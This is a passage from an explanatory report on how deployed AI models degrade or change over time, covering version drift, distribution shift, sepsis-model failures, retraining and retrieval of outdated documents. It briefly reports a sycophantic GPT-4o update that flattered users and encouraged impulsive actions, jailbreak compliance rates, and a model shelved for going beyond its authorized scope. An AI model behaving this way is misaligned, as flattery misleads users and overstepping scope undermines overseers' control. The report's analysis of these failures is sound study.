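The objection about primes doesn't apply to the happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers there were in a short range and told the model to think step by step. The June version mostly didn't follow that instruction, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June. When the researchers didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%. So the June version was no worse at answering directly,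 but it mostly skipped the steps that had made the March version accurate.

This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior. The model may still have had the ability, and a different instruction might have brought it out. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to users, who may have spent a long time finding instructions that work and now have to start again.

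The programming results depend even more on how people use the model. The June version wrapped its code in marks that format it on a chat screen, although it was told to return only code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized the newer model for adding formatting meant to help users. With the marks removed, its code was correct more often than the March version's, so a programmer who copied code from the screen would have seen accuracy rise by 18 points. A company whose software ran the answers directly would have seen it fall by 42 points. The test had only 50 easy problems, so neither figure is precise.

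Some of the other changes may have been deliberate. When Chen and colleagues tried a known trick for getting GPT-4 to answer questions it should refuse, it complied 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. They suggest that OpenAI probably strengthened the model's safety measures. They also found that the June version followed ordinary formatting instructions less well, but their results don't show whether one change caused the other.

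### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

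The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. For the feedback change, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

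OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it, but this kind of trial is poor at detecting flattery because users tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

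OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of answers that changed, and measuring the negative flip rate might not have helped. A test can count flips only on the cases it contains, and the cases that mattered here were missing. A mistake like this also affects many people immediately. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality.

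OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over behavior problems even if users seemed happy. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Its release had been planned for October. The fault may not have been new, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra had also gone out of scope in simulations.

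### Claude's serving faults in 2025

Answers can also get worse when the developer hasn't updated the model. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain about its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse until early September.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that different bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

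The bugs affected only some requests at any time. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic saying that one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later listed the older Opus 3 as affected too. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a summary of press coverage.

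The Decoder adds that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the complaints at first looked like the normal variation in a model's answers, which helps explain the delay.

Small faults are hard to detect. Suppose the airline's agent normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and a fault spoils half of the answers to 1% of requests. The error rate rises to about 5.5%. By a rough calculation, the airline would need to check about 31,000 cases from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a standard statistical test. Customers who get several bad answers may notice sooner, but they can't easily tell a fault from bad luck.

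Outside researchers have the same difficulty. *Low-Cost Assays* warns that companies change models and serving settings without notice, so a test of an old model shows only how it behaves as the company runs it now.

### Users who have learned an older model's habits

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that an update can also harm users by making what they know about a model outdated. They cite a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues on mental models, the ideas people form about what an AI system does well and badly. Someone who knows when a system tends to fail can check its work in those cases and trust it in others. If an update turns a correct answer wrong in a case they trust, they will probably miss the error.

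In the invented airline example, this can outweigh a real improvement. The new model's error rate in a normal week is 2.15%, compared with 3.05% for the old one. But suppose the staff have learned that the old model is bad at group rebookings, so they check all of those, correct every mistake and leave everything else to the agent.

| Kind of case | Errors as a share of all cases, old model | New model | Staff check these? |
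|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 0.80% | 1.20% | No |
| Refunds | 0.75% | 0.45% | No |
| Group rebookings | 1.50% | 0.50% | Yes |
| Errors that reach customers | 1.55% | 1.65% | |

The new model makes about 30% fewer errors, yet slightly more errors reach customers, because most of the improvement is in cases the staff were already correcting. The staff could check some of the simple changes instead, but they have no reason to do so unless someone compares the two models on each kind of case.

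Users can also learn to work around wrong answers. If the old model always gives the same wrong fare for one route, staff may know to correct it. If a new model gives a different wrong fare, that isn't a negative flip, because both answers are wrong, but the staff's correction no longer works. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore also count changes from one wrong answer to another, and argue that a model that can't improve on an old answer should at least stay consistent with it.

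Companies can give users time to adapt by keeping old versions available. OpenAI did this for developers in 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it kept each version for only a few months. A business that builds on a model therefore has to retest its own cases regularly, even if it was satisfied with the old version.

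## Errors that grow when the inputs change

The airline's error rate can also rise without a model update, as in the invented storm week. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same. Suppose the airline also has a model that flags invalid refund claims.

| What changes | Name | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Covariate shift | A storm brings more claims about long delays | Whether a given claim is valid |
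| The frequency of outcomes | Label shift | Invalid claims rise from 2% to 10% of the total | What valid and invalid claims look like |
| The right answer | Concept shift | The airline starts paying for delays of two hours instead of three | The claims that customers send |

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives all three from one equation. If x is a claim and y is the right answer, the chance of meeting that pair is:

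p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

A covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), the chance that a given claim is valid. A label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y), and a concept shift changes p(y | x) but not p(x). Real changes often combine these shifts. For example, a more generous refund rule changes which claims are valid and also brings in claims from people who had no reason to write before.

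### Detecting a shift without the right answers

The airline can detect a change in the mix by comparing new claims with old ones, for instance by length of delay. It can't tell from this whether errors have increased, because the model may handle the extra claims well.

A change in the frequency of outcomes can show up in the model's own flags. Suppose the model flags 90% of invalid claims and, wrongly, 5% of valid ones. If a share s of all claims is invalid, then:

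share flagged = 0.90 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.85 × s

When 2% of claims are invalid, the model flags 6.7% of all claims. If it starts flagging 13.5%, the airline can calculate that 10% of claims are now invalid, without checking any of them. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) turns this calculation into a statistical test. The model's error rate barely rises, from 5.1% to 5.5%, and its flags become more reliable, since 67% of flagged claims are now invalid, up from 27%.

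But the calculation works only if valid and invalid claims still look the way they used to. If a storm brought in many valid claims of a type the model tends to flag, the share of claims flagged would rise even with no increase in invalid claims.

A pure concept shift doesn't show up in the claims or the flags. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case in which all cats suddenly count as dogs while the pictures stay the same. After the airline's rule change, the model would keep flagging claims for delays of two and a half hours, and its records would look normal. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls such a shift unidentifiable without the correct answers. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the model's decisions against the current rule.

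### A growing share of rare cases

Suppose a model errs on 1% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, and rare cases grow from 1% to 10% of the total. If nothing else changes, the error rate before and after is:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.3%

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 30% = 3.9%

As in the storm week, only the mix of cases changes, but the error rate triples. Rare cases cause 23% of the errors before the change and 77% after it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this kind of change a sub-population shift.

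The change also affects which improvements are worth having. Suppose the airline can choose between a new model that halves errors on common cases and one that halves them on rare cases.

| | Error rate with 1% rare cases | With 10% rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Half the errors on common cases | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Half the errors on rare cases | 1.1% | 2.4% |

A test that uses the old mix of cases would favour the model that is better on common cases. After the shift, that model would make over 40% more errors than the other. The airline's choice would be easier if models that do better on familiar cases usually do better on unfamiliar ones too.

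### Accuracy on the line

When the inputs change, more capable image models often still make fewer errors than less capable ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran more than 100,000 evaluations on over 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They trained the models on one set of data, then measured their accuracy on new examples from the same source and on data that differed from it. In one test, the models were trained and first tested on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In another, they had to name animals in photos from cameras at new locations.

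When the researchers plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the models fell close to a straight line in most of the tests. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. More training data, longer training or a different model size usually moved a model along the line. The researchers conclude that, in these settings, models that perform better on familiar data reliably perform better on shifted data too.

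The line is straight only on a probit scale, which stretches out the scores near 0% and 100%. In symbols, where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into its position on that scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Even on the line, models usually do worse on shifted data than on familiar data. For an invented line with a = 1 and b = −0.5, the gap looks like this:

| Accuracy on familiar data | On shifted data | Errors per 1,000, familiar | Errors per 1,000, shifted |
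|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 100 | 217 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 10 | 34 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 1 | 5 |

Errors on shifted data fall at every step, so capability helps. But the ratio of errors on shifted data to errors on familiar data rises from about two in the first row to almost five in the last. A developer who tests only on familiar data would underestimate errors in use by a growing factor. A different line would give different ratios, and with a steep enough line the ratio could shrink.

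The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

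Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data are enough to cause this when a model can use irrelevant details to fit them.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related pattern to predict accuracy on shifted data from how often models agree with one another, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. The method would not help after a refund rule changed, though, because models that had all learned the old rule would agree on the wrong answer.

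### Questions from after the training cutoff

Miller's models all learned from the same familiar data, whereas developers train today's language models on different collections of text. Each collection ends at a training cutoff, so anything written later is new to the model unless it can look it up. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predict text best when it comes from about the same years as their training data. Their predictions get worse as the gap grows, especially for text from later years. Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that increasing a model's size alone doesn't fix this decline, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) recounts.

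*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests current models on human-written puzzles. All nine models in this comparison scored lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | 2020 or earlier | After the cutoff | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 |
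| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 |

The ranking hardly changes, apart from Grok 4.7, which falls from sixth to eighth. This fits the pattern in the image models, where a better score on familiar data predicts a better score on shifted data, though a gap remains between the two scores. The evidence is thin, because only 56 puzzles came from after the cutoff and only the three largest drops are more than twice their standard error. All nine models declined, but that isn't strong evidence either, because they all faced the same 56 puzzles and a hard batch would lower every score.

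The paper leaves open two explanations for the drop in scores on newer puzzles. The newer puzzles may be harder, especially for weaker models, or the older puzzles and their solutions may have been in some models' training data. In the second case, those models' scores on the older puzzles were too high, and their lower scores on the newer ones show how well they solve unfamiliar puzzles.

Whether accuracy drops after the cutoff also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models with questions drawn from scientific papers spread over 26 months. Accuracy fell after the cutoff when the questions asked for missing words from the papers, but not when a language model wrote questions about the same papers. A drop that earlier researchers had found with a set of questions based on Wikipedia also disappeared when a language model rephrased them.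 A drop at the cutoff may therefore partly reflect how well a model remembers particular wording, and the absence of a drop doesn't prove that memory played no part.

More capable models may decline faster when the inputs change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about legal questions, summarises earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy more quickly on tasks about the future. A newer model can still make fewer errors than its predecessor. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the older model's falls from 60% to 55%, the newer model is still more accurate, but its error rate has grown by half and the older model's by an eighth.

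The same paper describes tests on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence appeared. This kind of change is called concept shift. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did much worse when the question required an up-to-date answer. They often gave outdated answers because their training text contained so much of the older literature.

A model can avoid some of these errors by declining to answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events they couldn't have predicted. For events after the cutoff, Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined to answer 13% of the questions, and its Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. The paper attributes the difference to how developers train models to handle uncertainty. But, as with half-known subjects, declining is harder when a drug guideline has changed, because the model still has the old answer.

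### Decline with age in simpler models

A developer can't easily train a large language model thousands of times to see how it ages, but smaller models make this possible. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets:

- temperature and humidity in Basel
- delays at four outpatient clinics
- flight delays at 15 US airports
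- the prices of 11 stocks

They trained each model on one year of data and tested it on later data, up to several years on for some datasets. They repeated this 20,000 times with random dates. They then divided the average squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means a typical prediction missed by about 40% more.

They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. The paper doesn't say how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so the figure shows that decline was common but not how bad it usually was. The type of model made a large difference. On the same weather data, a neural network did well for a year and then began to fail badly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. Some models' errors also rose and fell with the seasons, particularly when their training data covered only three months.

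Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data, because they chose datasets without abrupt changes and started their models at random dates. Their argument isn't fully convincing, since a record of flight delays can look steady while the causes of delay change, which would be a concept shift. If the causes change gradually all the time, older models will do worse whatever their starting date. The better evidence for their view is that two models given the same data can age very differently.

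Other studies have also found that models get worse with age, though they didn't repeat this experiment. *Dyport* tested biomedical prediction models with training data up to 2015 and found that all of them got gradually worse on data from 2016 to 2022. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. By 2017 to 2019, the model missed one more case among every 11 patients with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among every 89 patients without it.

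### The Epic sepsis model

Flaws in the original design explain much of the best-known failure of a sepsis model outside its developer's tests, although the failure is often blamed on distribution shift. Epic Systems, which makes the patient record software in many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

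Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Their totals, at the alert threshold they used, imply these counts:

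| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its overall error rate was about 20%, while a system that never gave an alert would have had an error rate of less than 7%. For rare conditions, misses and false alarms therefore have to be counted separately. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

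In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap with Epic's figures to how the company developed the model. He says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, although a patient receiving them may already be being treated for the infection.

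A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital supports this explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection.

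All three calculations used the same model and hospital, so distribution shift can't explain the fall from 87% to 53%. The 87% is above Epic's own range, so the model could match its advertised scores in a new hospital if the test included predictions made too late to be useful. The two definitions of sepsis weren't identical, so shift could still have caused a smaller loss.

Differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals that one team studied, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more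 common.

A higher frequency of sepsis can't lower the AUROC by itself, because the measure compares one patient with sepsis and one without, however many there are of each. Patients with sepsis must also have been harder to tell apart from those without it. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people.

Not every model lost accuracy in new settings. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80.

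COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained about how many there were.

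Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the old number of alerts would have been 14% of the smaller number of patients. The rest must have come from the 43% increase in alerts. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the extra alerts were wrong or more patients were in danger. The airline would have the same problem if its model suddenly flagged more claims.

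Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
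|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, and its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the predictions made before doctors acted. This suggests Epic fixed much of the design problem. All four health systems had first trained it on their own data, so the study can't show how well it would transfer without that step.

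The model's performance still varied between sites and was lowest at the two specialist centres, where patients tended to be more complex. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or face far more false alarms. The test left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

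By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

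## What retraining repairs and when to do it

The health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had all trained it on their own patients first. Retraining like this costs money and can make a model get cases wrong that it used to get right. It also can't remove errors unrelated to old training data.

| Source of the error | Airline example | Does newer data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated facts | The model applies last year's refund rule | Yes, if the new data follow the new rule |
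| A changed mix of cases | Storms bring more group rebookings | Usually, if the data contain enough of them |
| A missing kind of case | The agent has never seen a refund split between two cards | Yes, once someone collects examples |
| Missing information in the input | The claim form doesn't ask why the flight was late | No |
| A wrong objective | Training rewards the agent for short conversations | No |
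| Wrong labels | Staff recorded valid claims as invalid | No |

Missing information limits how low the error rate can go. Suppose the airline pays only for delays that it caused, but its form doesn't ask about the cause, and 70% of otherwise identical claims are valid. A model that approves them all is wrong 30% of the time, and no other rule does better. To reduce these errors, the airline has to add a question about the cause to the form.

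A person has to correct wrong labels. International guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of how researchers test medical AI. Retraining on more records with the old labels would not have helped, because the models would have learned the old definition again.

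### From the first warning to the release

Retraining usually starts when someone checks a random sample of recent decisions and finds that errors have increased. Detecting a small increase can require checking thousands of cases. Complaints may arrive sooner, but customers rarely report errors in their favor, such as a refund that is too large.

The developer then collects correct answers for the kinds of case that went wrong. This can be slow. A hospital, for example, may wait weeks to learn whether a patient survived. After a change in the refund rule, past claims have the wrong labels, so the developer also has to relabel or remove them. The training data should still include examples of other tasks, or the model may lose the ability to do them.

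Before release, the developer runs the old and new models on the same cases, none of them used in training, and counts negative flips for each kind of case. In a staged release, the developer then gives the new model to a few users first and keeps the old one ready. This catches common faults better than rare ones. If the airline handles a million cases a month and sends 1% of them to the new model, that model gets about 2,300 cases in its first week. An error that affects one case in 10,000 has only about a 20% chance of appearing that week.

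### How often to retrain

Suppose each retraining costs C and returns the error rate to its starting level, and that errors then cost G more per month with every month that passes. If each wrong case costs the airline $20 and the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, G is 1,000,000 × 0.002 × $20, or $40,000. After t months, errors cost G × t more per month than at the start, which adds up to GT²/2 over an interval of T months. The average monthly cost is therefore:

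C/T + GT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + G/2, is zero, which gives:

T = √(2C/G)

If C is $100,000, the best interval is √5, or about 2.2 months.

| Interval | Retraining, per month | Extra errors, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 2.2 months | $44,700 | $44,700 | $89,400 |
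| 3 months | $33,300 | $60,000 | $93,300 |
| 6 months | $16,700 | $120,000 | $136,700 |

Retraining slightly too often or too rarely adds little cost. If the airline thinks G is twice its true value, it will retrain every 1.6 months and pay only 6% more than necessary.

Retraining can also break cases that used to work, and the effect on the schedule depends on how long they stay broken. If they cost $80,000 in total before staff repair them, the full cost of each retraining is $180,000 and the best interval rises to 3 months. If they stay broken until the next retraining, which then breaks a similar number of others, they add the same monthly loss however often the airline retrains. The best interval is still 2.2 months, but starting to retrain may no longer be worthwhile. Permanent damage is worse because it builds up with each retraining. If each one adds $10,000 a month in losses and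 the airline will use the system for another year, the next retraining costs about $220,000 and is best done about 3.3 months after the last one.

Real decay is rarely this steady. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the straight line and forecast how accurate the present model and its possible replacements will be. They minimise this total:

α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

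Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. For the airline, α is $100,000 divided by $20 million, or 0.005. Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile, but it can be loose. With the airline's figures and a 12-month horizon, this limit rules out retraining only if each one costs more than about $4.8 million, while the straight-line model rules it out above about $1.4 million.

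They compared their method with drift alarms, which trigger retraining whenever the data change noticeably, and with CARA, an earlier method that also considers cost. These are average results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

| Method | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
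| Drift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Regol and colleagues' forecasts | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm triggered the same number of retrainings at either price because it doesn't factor in cost. It also doesn't measure whether a change matters to users. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates house prices. If prices have changed for studio apartments but users ask about mansions, retraining will hardly improve the answers.

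The forecasts had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh, flight delays. But when the cost of retraining was low, the forecasts led to fewer than half the optimal number of retrainings. Regol and colleagues also found that misjudging α did little harm, which agrees with the simple formula. Most of their models were small and quick to retrain, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

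### Forgetting, and how to add abstention without it

Training changes numbers inside a model that many of its skills depend on, so teaching it one thing can make it worse at another. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model that answers questions about images. In a test of 5,626 questions, extra training on 677 questions corrected 57 wrong answers but made 29 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 28.

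Zhang then tried to make the retrained model abstain when a question had no right answer, for instance because the picture didn't match the question. Ordinary training on such examples raised correct abstention from 55% to 87%, but the model lost 140 correct answers and kept only 23 of the 57 it had just learned.

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter. A small classifier uses the scores the model gives to possible first words of its answer to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the filter replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang used a separate set of questions to choose the threshold, setting it as high as possible without losing any correct answers on that set.

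| Method | Correct abstention | Correct answers lost | Old errors fixed | New skills kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 54.6% | 0 | 0 | 57 of 57 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 of 57 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 of 57 |
| EmbLoRA, an earlier method | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 of 57 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 of 57 |

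EmbLoRA repaired 41 answers to answerable questions but broke 62 that had been correct, so its accuracy on those questions fell by less than half a point. ReFrain can only withhold answers, so it can't introduce new wrong answers or correct old ones. At ReFrain's strictest setting, the model abstained on only 7 more unanswerable questions per hundred than it did without ReFrain.

The choice is less clear on new material. In a further test with 912 answerable questions about diagrams, ReFrain again lost no answers, but ordinary training lost only 4, fixed 5, and abstained correctly more often than either ReFrain setting. The questions were multiple choice and always offered "none of the above", so an airline agent that answers in its own words would need another way to decline.

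### Outcomes that the model has changed

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data later used to retrain it. Suppose a hospital model flags a group of patients, 30% of whom would die without extra care. Doctors give them that care, and only 10% die. A model retrained on those records learns that such patients have a 10% risk and may stop flagging them. If doctors then stop giving the extra care, the death rate goes back to 30%.

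*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. The simulation kept the share of deaths that the model caught at 90%. After a single retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the alerts and how well the treatment worked.

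Using one model also made others perform worse. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* attributes such declines to the models' own success.

These results all come from simulations, and real doctors may respond less consistently. But the mechanism is simple, so developers should expect it wherever people act on predictions. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to record when a model influenced care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another remedy, which is to predict what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment. The best data for that come from randomised trials, because in ordinary records the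 sickest patients also get the most care.

The airline could make the same mistake. If its model rejects a valid claim and the customer gives up, the records show a rejected claim that nobody disputed. A developer who treats that as a correct decision will train the next model to reject similar claims.

### Training on the output of other models

New training text also contains more and more writing by earlier models. In the worst case, each generation learns only from the one before. Suppose one in 1,000 texts covers a rare kind of case, and each model learns from 1,000 texts that its predecessor wrote. The chance that none of them covers the rare case is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and once it has disappeared, no later model can learn it. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

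In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round prevented most of the damage.

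Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to all the earlier data, errors stopped growing. In a simple statistical model, the error due to noise after n rounds is n times its first value if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, that error never exceeds 1.65 times its first value.

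*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) gives the other side some support. In its theory and small experiments, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. The two results are compatible, since errors can stay bounded and still be higher than with clean data.

Total collapse seems unlikely for a developer that keeps its original data, but losing rare cases is a reasonable worry. The risk also depends on how easily the model-written training data can be checked. Code that passes good tests can be useful training material, but a million refund decisions are much harder to verify.

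### Giving the model current documents

A developer can often correct outdated facts without retraining by having the system look up a document before it answers. The correction takes effect as soon as someone replaces the document, and the model keeps everything it learned in training because it isn't retrained. This works only if the document is up to date.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose accepted answers had changed. It gave models an outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without help. Even with no instruction to trust the document, Meta's Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Alibaba's Qwen 37%. When told to follow the document, they abandoned 66% and 75%. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were using what they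 read without judging whether it still applied.

Outdated documents can make even more capable models less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly on its own, but abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers after reading one outdated document. It had probably been instructed to follow the document.

We can use these figures to estimate how current the documents must be for retrieval to help. Let r be the chance that the system finds a current document, a the model's accuracy without documents, and p the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns. If the model answers correctly 98% of the time with a current document, and an outdated one never corrects a mistake, then:

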